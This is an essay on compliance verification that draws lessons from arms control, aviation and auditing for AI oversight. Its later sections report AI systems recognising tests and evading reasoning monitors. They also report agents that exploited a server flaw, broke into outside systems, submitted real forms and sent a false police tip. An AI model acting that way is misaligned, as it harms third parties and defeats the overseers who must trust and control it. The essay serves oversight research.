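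North Korea gave the agency a chance to show what its scientists could do. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium from used reactor fuel on a single occasion, in 1990. Inspectors wiped equipment at the site with cloths and sent the dust to laboratories. Plutonium from a reactor includes a form called plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Separating plutonium from fuel removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is approximately

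2^(t/14.3) − 1.

The ratio is about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. If North Korea had told the truth, all of the dust would have indicated the same date, but it indicated at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. A few specks of dust showed that the declaration was false, but could not show how much plutonium the country had hidden.

The agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea had stored the waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on the country to comply but imposed no sanctions. In 1994 the United States negotiated a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze until the deal collapsed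 in 2002. The Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, days after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb and more than fourteen years after the inspectors collected the dust.

The discovery helped bring about a deal that stopped North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. The scientists had done their part about as well as anyone could ask, but North Korea could still refuse inspections and gain more from the other side by doing so.

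In Iran's case, an opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear sites in 2002, and inspectors then established that Iran had broken its obligations. This time the Security Council did impose sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and brought back its own sanctions, even though the agency's reports showed that Iran was complying. Iran later began to exceed the limits. Inspectors can't guarantee that violations will be punished or compliance rewarded when others decide how to respond to their findings.

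### A treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectorate. Members exchange information voluntarily, and a member that suspects another of a violation can raise the matter with that country or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors, not the convention, exposed the program.

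The 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people, shows how much difference access can make. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. When outside researchers could visit in 1992, they plotted where the victims had been and compared the map with weather records. Most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory on the same day. A team with access could have used the same simple method in 1979.

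Both the nuclear and the biological treaty leave punishment to the Security Council, but only the nuclear treaty has inspectors, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what inspectors contribute. Biological weapons are harder to find, though, because a small laboratory can make them with equipment that also makes vaccines, whereas a nuclear program usually needs large plants and rare materials. And even if inspectors had exposed the Soviet biological weapons program, the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action by the Council.

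Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to agree on inspections in the 1990s. The United States rejected the resulting plan in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose its biotechnology companies' trade secrets. AI developers have similar secrets and could make the same objection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has about 100 inspectors, and any member can request a short-notice inspection of another. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments have tended not to request one when the suspect has a powerful ally. They suggest that an AI treaty should let unusual patterns in computer use trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

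### When a regulator borrows the company's experts

The opposite problem arises when a regulator has plenty of power but relies on the company for technical judgment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse to approve an aircraft model or ground every plane of that model already flying. But it has far fewer engineers than the manufacturers, so it authorises some of their employees to approve designs on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees belonged to the unit that approved designs for the FAA, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

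The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing originally meant it to act only at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. The FAA group that decided what pilots needed to know did not learn about the low-speed change until after the first crash. Boeing had also persuaded the group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

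In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed into the sea off Indonesia and killed 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so.

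Boeing's engineers had expertise, and some of those acting for the FAA had noticed problems. But they worked for a company that was racing a competitor and wanted to avoid expensive pilot training. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Before the first crash, the FAA had too little independent knowledge of the software to ask the right questions. Its inaction afterwards is harder to blame on delegation, because by then it had its own alarming estimate and the power to act on it.

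The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades before the MAX, and flying became very safe during that time, so delegation doesn't always fail. An established industry with well-understood designs may need less independent checking. But the MAX went wrong because of a new feature, and frontier AI models get new features all the time.

Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Congress had already passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA a say in which of their employees may act on the agency's behalf. The law kept delegation in place, since the FAA would need many more engineers to do the work itself.

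## Who chooses and pays the verifier

Many of the people who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA worked for Boeing, which wanted it approved. Hiring an outside auditor solves only part of this problem, because the company usually chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. This is called the auditee-pays model. An auditor that reports a breach may lose that client and scare off others.

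An auditor that cares only about money will report a breach honestly if

q × V < x × D.

Suppose an auditor expects $1 million in future profit from a client, and an unfavorable report would raise the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. Honesty then has an expected cost of $400,000. If a false report has a 5 percent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $3 million, lying has an expected cost of only $150,000, so the auditor doesn't report the breach. If the chance of exposure rises to 20 percent, the expected cost of lying rises to $600,000 and the auditor reports the breach. Many auditors are more honest than this, but a client can shop around for one that isn't.

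### Auditing factories in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered highly polluting plants to hire private auditors because government inspections seemed to be failing. The auditors had to visit each plant in three seasons, measure its pollution and report to the regulator. The safeguards looked strict. Each four-person team needed qualifications in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any auditor that filed a false report.

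*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audit reports were largely unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although taking the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of them. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit, with 73 percent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Independent teams measured the same chimneys and found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

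The researchers and the regulator then chose about half of 473 plants by lottery and changed the rules for them. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

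False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more honestly under the new ones, so the drop was not due to better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. The reduction came almost entirely from water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings cuts it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

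The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit. More honest audits seem to have changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was willing to act on them.

### Which part of the reform worked

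The plants received all the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The best separate evidence is for the accuracy bonus, because it started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling as they cleaned up, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The other plants showed no jump. But because this evidence comes from a comparison over time, something else that changed for the reformed plants that year could have caused the jump.

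The evidence for repeat measurements is weaker. Audit firms whose work had recently been re-checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, presumably because they realized somebody might check those readings too.

Random assignment and central payment take control away from the audited company, but there is no evidence on the effect of either one alone. Auditors reported more honestly from the start of the first year, before the bonus, so some combination of assignment, central payment, higher fees and re-checks must have helped. Higher fees alone probably don't explain the improvement, because audit firms that earned them at some plants still reported less honestly at others.

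Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. If a public body assigned auditors but paid them too little, the auditors would still skip measurements. This reasoning is convincing, but the experiment does not prove that a central fund would work on its own.

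The old system also suggests that weaker remedies may not be enough. Auditors already had to rotate between plants and could lose their licenses, but they still filed false reports. An auditor that left one plant after three years needed another client, who probably wanted leniency too, and the regulator seldom looked closely at the reports. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but they followed it for only two years. Over a longer period, the people doing the re-checks might have started to collude with the auditors.

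### Inspecting the auditors

The United States chose a different remedy for financial audits. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect audit firms and penalize bad work. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

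The board inspects the auditors of all companies registered with the SEC, which makes it hard to find uninspected American auditors for comparison. But some foreign governments barred the board from inspecting auditors on their territory, as China did until 2022. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. The difference appeared whether or not the country had its own audit regulator.

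Countries that keep foreign inspectors out probably differ in other ways that affect audits, so inspections may not explain the whole difference. Frequent warnings may also be inaccurate. But inspections seem to improve even audits that the board cannot examine. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries. The companies were not listed in the United States, but their auditors were registered with the board. The companies' audits improved after the auditor's first inspection, by more than the threat of inspection alone could explain.

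In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) found results consistent with inspections prompting auditors to fix weaknesses in how they audit companies' internal controls. They also explain that an auditor might resist because stricter audits lead to higher fees and more unfavorable opinions, both of which make a client more likely to dismiss its auditor. In terms of the condition above, inspections raise x but do not change q or V.

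### AI developers and their evaluators

Under several American proposals, licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would check AI developers. The developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, calls this a key design flaw. Supporters expect competition between IVOs to produce better technical standards than an agency could write. But firms compete to give their customers what they want. In Gujarat, such competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one properly, even though auditors could lose their licenses.

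A small market might encourage more honesty, because a well-known verifier has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but think American experience shows that reputation is not enough without oversight. But AI verifiers have very few potential customers, so one that upset a frontier developer might lose a large share of its business, while an auditor in Gujarat who lost one plant could find another.

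Developers have influence even over evaluators they don't pay. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control, has avoided charging developers for its evaluations, but it needs them to grant access. It is also much smaller than the companies it studies. Its announced funding in 2024 included about $17 million in donations through one philanthropic program.

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI asked METR to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

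In November OpenAI arranged longer assessments by the research labs METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These also support its promises under the White House Accord, which lets companies choose their own auditors. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the team members and chooses which of its employees they can speak to.

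If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Some of the terms protect the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can also tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. None of the twelve safety policies that Stelling and colleagues read had promised these protections.

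Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, differs in that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but the prospect of a sale like that could influence an evaluator far more than a fee.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

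Verifiers rely on developers' employees to tell them what they have missed. In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety, and two of them said the company had objected to their contact with outside evaluators.

Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). He said OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, says in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, implying that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Jasmine Wang, a program manager, said the reason OpenAI gave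 her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It added that the breach went beyond what they had described and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The three wrote in an open letter that they had coordinated with board members and top executives on their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. If so, the contacts were probably authorized, but some of what they shared may not have been. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders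 can't tell who is right.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI chose METR as one of its assessors in November. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the remaining employees don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong, and a cautious person would now say less to an evaluator. Written rules on what employees may discuss would help, but legal protection would help more because the company could not withdraw it.

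### What the remedies would fix

Most proposed remedies deal with one source of pressure on verifiers and leave others in place.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees, paid by developers into a common fund | A developer can't withhold or bargain over the fee | A developer that still chooses its verifier can pick a lenient one |
| Assignment by a public body | A reputation for leniency no longer wins business | The public body may choose badly, and the developer still controls access |
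| Rotation | A verifier has less to lose from upsetting any one client | The next client may want leniency too, and each new verifier has to learn the developer's systems |
| Cooling-off periods before verifiers' staff can join a developer | Staff have less reason to please a future employer | Fewer experts may be willing to become verifiers |
| An inspector of auditors | False or careless reports are more likely to come to light | Clients can still dismiss strict verifiers |
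| Mandatory liability insurance | An outside company loses money if it misjudges the risk | The insurer has little reason to care about losses above the policy's limit |

Pooling fees and having a public body assign verifiers work best together, as in Gujarat. Many firms there could measure water pollution, but few organizations can judge whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. If only one is qualified, the public body has no one else to assign.

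Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of work. That probably applies to AI developers, though a long assignment gives the two sides more time to become friendly. Rotation limits this only slightly in a small field. If three qualified verifiers took turns of three years each, each would return six years after leaving, and so would have a reason to leave on good terms.

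OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its protocols, but these are awkward for the same reason. If an expert could earn $500,000 a year more at a developer, a two-year ban on working there would cost her up to $1 million, which a nonprofit could hardly make up.

### Insurance as verification

The AI Frontiers essay proposes mandatory liability insurance because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. A developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that overlooked a danger to please its client would have to pay for the damage. This approach has worked in other industries. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured because it had to pay when they exploded.

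Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous. Critics object that insurers can't price an AI catastrophe because they have no record of past losses. If nothing goes wrong in n years of observation, insurers can rule out only annual risks above roughly 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. If they had observed 20 models for three years each without a catastrophe, the annual risk per model could still be about 5 percent. A fair annual premium for $1 billion of cover could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to $50 million. New models also differ from old ones, so this record may be a poor guide.

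Nuclear power shows how insurers might respond to limited data. American insurers agreed to cover nuclear plants in the 1950s, when they had almost no accident data, but they offered only $60 million per plant. In 1957 Congress added up to $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the combined total. It later required reactor owners to pay into a shared fund if any of them had a serious accident. So a lack of data need not prevent insurance, but it can limit how much insurers will risk. A similar fund for AI developers would give each of them a reason to worry about its competitors' safety.

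The limit greatly weakens an insurer's incentive to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose that an accident would cause $100 billion in damage, that the policy pays up to $1 billion, and that better testing would reduce the annual risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The testing would prevent an average of $50 million in damage a year but save the insurer only $500,000. If the testing cost $5 million a year, the insurer would lose money by paying for it, even though the benefit to society would be ten times the cost.

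Insurers also care only about harm that leads to claims, so they have little reason to check whether a developer published its safety framework on time. If somebody sues the developer, the insurer usually helps defend it and would rather not have a critical inspection report made public, because the plaintiff could use it in court.

### Governments can look away too

Government inspectors don't need to win clients, but some hope to work for the companies they inspect. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The prospect of a better job can also make officials stricter. In 2015 deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later joined firms defending clients against the agency had generally been more aggressive in enforcement, perhaps to show their skills. An AI tester might try to impress a developer by finding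 a serious flaw, or hold back to avoid annoying a future employer.

Former officials can also take secrets with them. Staff who left the PCAOB for the accounting firm KPMG helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG used the lists to improve its paperwork before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams. A former government AI tester could similarly tell a developer which questions are in a secret test, and the developer could then train its model to pass.

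Political leaders may not want honest findings either. A government that sees its AI companies as a national asset, or uses their models in its armed forces, may not welcome a report that the models are unsafe. CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, has already faced political pressure. One protection is to appoint a verifier's leaders for fixed terms and allow their removal only for serious misconduct. Congress protected the members of the PCAOB this way, but the Supreme Court struck down the limits on their removal in 2010. The SEC removed the board's chair in 2021, after a change of president, and the next chair stepped down in 2025 at the request of another new SEC head. Fees on companies and brokers funded the board, so it didn't depend on Congress for its annual budget, but this didn't protect its leaders from being replaced.

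## Why findings from other fields may not hold for AI companies

The evidence so far comes from governments, factories, banks and aircraft makers. AI developers differ from them in several ways that affect how much a government gains from legal powers or from technical skill.

### A government can compel a company

Treaty scholars argue about sanctions partly because governments find it hard to organise them against each other. A government punishing a company in its own country doesn't need other governments' help, and the company can't veto the punishment. A law also binds companies that would never have volunteered, so the selection effect that makes treaties hard to study mostly disappears. The management school's case against sanctions is therefore much weaker for AI companies, which favours enforcement power.

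In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites. The same day, the US administration told AI companies to fix such incidents and notify anyone affected, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. No treaty body could have responded that quickly. But a government that can compel companies may choose not to. A month earlier, President Trump had called the companies' agreement to police themselves "morally binding", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

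A government also has this advantage only over companies under its jurisdiction. The United States can't send inspectors to a Chinese developer without China's consent. The treaty research applies with little change to promises that governments make to each other about their AI companies.

### Too few developers for statistics

California's study of workplace inspections covered more than 800 workplaces and found a 9 percent reduction in injuries. An effect that size would be undetectable among a handful of AI companies. Suppose there are ten frontier developers and a government picks five by lottery to inspect. All five keep their promises, while only two of the other five do. If seven of the ten were going to comply anyway, the lottery alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, one time in six. Governments will have to design AI inspections without the kind of evidence that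 exists for workplace inspections.

There is also much less reason to inspect AI developers at random. Environmental regulators use random inspection because they can visit only a small fraction of the sites they oversee, but a government could keep staff at every frontier developer all year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) loosely estimates that the most thorough audits could cost several million dollars a year. At $5 million per developer, auditing ten developers would cost $50 million, which is little compared with what they spend on training models. The Federal Reserve study suggests that such close supervision can be effective, at least when the supervisors have enforcement powers.

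The small number of AI companies makes technical capacity more affordable, but it may make penalties less credible. A state with hundreds of paper mills can close one without much harm to its economy, but AI developers know that a government that relies on three or four of them, perhaps for its own defence, will hesitate to stop any one.

### Nothing like an emissions reading

Gujarat's auditors lied about particle levels in chimney smoke, but everyone agreed on how to measure them and what the legal limit was. There is no agreed way to measure dangerous abilities in AI models, and the tests used instead quickly become outdated.

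UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. These results show that Astra is stronger than Sol but not by how much, and the test can't be used to rank the next model against Astra. UK AISI warned that its results are only a lower bound on what the models can do.

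Models can also recognise tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of doing so than its predecessor, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi expects later models in the series to be aware of tests all the time unless OpenAI changes course. That is a guess, but a low score for dangerous behaviour is less reassuring if the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

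Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. Outside researchers helped to expose this by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. An AI inspector could likewise study records of how a model behaves in real use, but the developer holds those records. Someone also designed Volkswagen's software to recognise tests, so prosecutors had people to charge, whereas a model may learn to do so without anyone intending it.

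Even competent outsiders can disagree with a developer about what a number refers to. METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A few days later Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for such acceleration. thezvi thinks no one can be confident in that conclusion given METR's estimate. But the estimate was for a different, unreleased model, though its abilities were fairly similar.

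This difference strengthens the case for technical capacity more than any other, because someone has to keep building new tests and judging whether the old ones are still informative. If legislators had written a passing score on UK AISI's network into law early in 2026, the rule would have been out of date before the end of the year.

### Systems that change within weeks

SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. It sent OpenAI its first findings four days later, received changed versions of the model on 6 November, and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

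SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes what those three weeks achieved. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with all safeguards on had refused throughout, so the weakness was in a second layer of protection. Still, skilled testers with no power to punish OpenAI got the weakness fixed before release. A lawsuit over the early version would have reached court long after OpenAI had replaced it. But OpenAI was free to ignore the finding, and a less cooperative developer might have done so.

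Yearly audits have the same problem as lawsuits. If a developer replaces its main model every two months, an audit of that model describes the current product for only two months of the year. The developer can also change a product without replacing the model, for instance by relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose reviewing slow-changing things, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. They would use software to monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously, and a finding would lapse automatically once its assumptions were no longer true.

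The need for speed therefore favours technical staff already in place over courts. A standing legal right of access also becomes more valuable, because a tester who has to negotiate access to each new model could spend most of the three weeks on the contract. Court rulings on what a safety framework requires would also remain useful, as long as the company doesn't rewrite the framework.

### How much an audit can establish

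An audit can be right about everything it examined and still mislead people about the company. An auditor may correctly find that the public product is well protected without examining a riskier model that staff use internally, or model weights that are badly secured. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how many such errors an audit has ruled out. Each higher level requires more access for the auditor.

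| Level | Length | Main access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take great skill to bring out, practices that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the insides of important systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
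| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything and interview anyone relevant | Tampered monitoring systems, collusion, compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, checks on the chips themselves, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

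SecureBio's assessment was about as long as a typical AAL-1 audit. An auditor at that level might conclude that in three weeks it found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would also rerun some of the company's own tests and check that the audited model is the one customers use. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best anyone was doing. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 was feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors first invested in protecting trade secrets and agreeing on methods.

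AAL-1 and AAL-2 can reveal mistakes and carelessness, but probably not fraud. If the management school is right about AI developers and most of their breaches are unintentional, AAL-2 might be enough. A government that thinks some developers would lie to it needs at least AAL-3.

AAL-3 is out of reach partly because auditors would have to account for a company's computing power. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which gives it 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month, and its declared work accounts for 2.7 million of them. The other 300,000 could be idle time and repairs, or they could be a secret training run using 10,000 chips all month. To tell which, auditors need records that the company cannot forge, and nobody yet has a reliable way to produce them for all of a large developer's operations. Auditors also need software that detects when a model's behaviour drifts, and much better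 ways of studying what happens inside the model. AAL-3 also depends on institutions that are missing. It calls for several accredited auditors working for years, paid by someone other than the company, and a body that inspects the auditors' work.

At AAL-4, the auditor can't trust the hardware. Chips would have to generate proof of what they had computed, and inspectors would take some chips apart to look for tampering. A related technology lets outsiders test a model without the tester or the developer revealing secrets to the other. As of January, Anthropic and UK AISI had tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

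Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and so would gain from more demand for audits. But they call AAL-4 infeasible today, which does little to promote audits.

Most of the work needed before anyone can carry out these audits is engineering. But auditors would also need the authority to examine anything, which is effectively a legal power, and few companies would grant it by contract. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 probably requires government involvement.

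### Harm that nobody can undo

Fines may work less well for AI companies than for paper mills. A regulator can fine a mill that exceeds its pollution limit, and the mill can comply afterwards. If a thief copies a model's weights, or a released model helps someone start an epidemic, a later fine can't undo the harm. The prospect of a fine may not deter the company much either. A developer worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest.

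The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that the threat of lawsuits works poorly, and safety rules set in advance work better, when a company can't pay for the harm it might cause or might never be sued for it. He added that the quality of these rules depends on the regulator's knowledge of the risk, which is often worse than the company's.

Regulators could punish developers for skipping precautions rather than for causing disasters. Developers would skip tests far more often than they caused catastrophes, so regulators would have violations to detect, and the fines could be small enough for developers to pay. But if the potential harm is bad enough, a government will also want the power to stop a release.

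Suppose that 1 percent of new models are dangerous, that each delay costs $50 million, and that developers use the delay to remove any danger. The mediocre inspector from earlier caught 80 percent of breaches and wrongly accused 10 percent of innocent companies. With the same accuracy on 1,000 models, he would delay 8 dangerous ones and 99 safe ones, so each dangerous model stopped would cost about $670 million in delays. The skilled inspector, who caught 95 percent and wrongly accused 2 percent, would reduce that to about $150 million. If a dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage, either inspector would prevent far more damage than the delays cost.

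The best argument for putting legal authority first is that, when the stakes are this high, the power to stop a release is worth having even if the people who use it aren't very skilled. However, the mediocre inspector misses two dangerous models in every thousand, while the skilled inspector misses one in every two thousand. A regulator that holds up twelve safe models for every dangerous one also probably won't keep its powers for long.

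### When the company doesn't know

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms altogether. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it.

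The Pulse of NH reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic was unaware of the tip for 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the warning.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed several other types of incident on 9 October. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives more detail. One model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server, and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation. Another submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. In two cases, Claude accessed public data without paying the usual fee. Anthropic's agents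 also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, according to The Insider.

Anthropic describes most of this as "persistence", meaning Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The problem isn't confined to one developer. In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or worrying model behaviour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

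More serious incidents also went unnoticed for months. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material to share with METR, an outside verifier, and found a fourth incident from January. Gathering the records for METR had therefore helped to expose a breach before METR read any of them.

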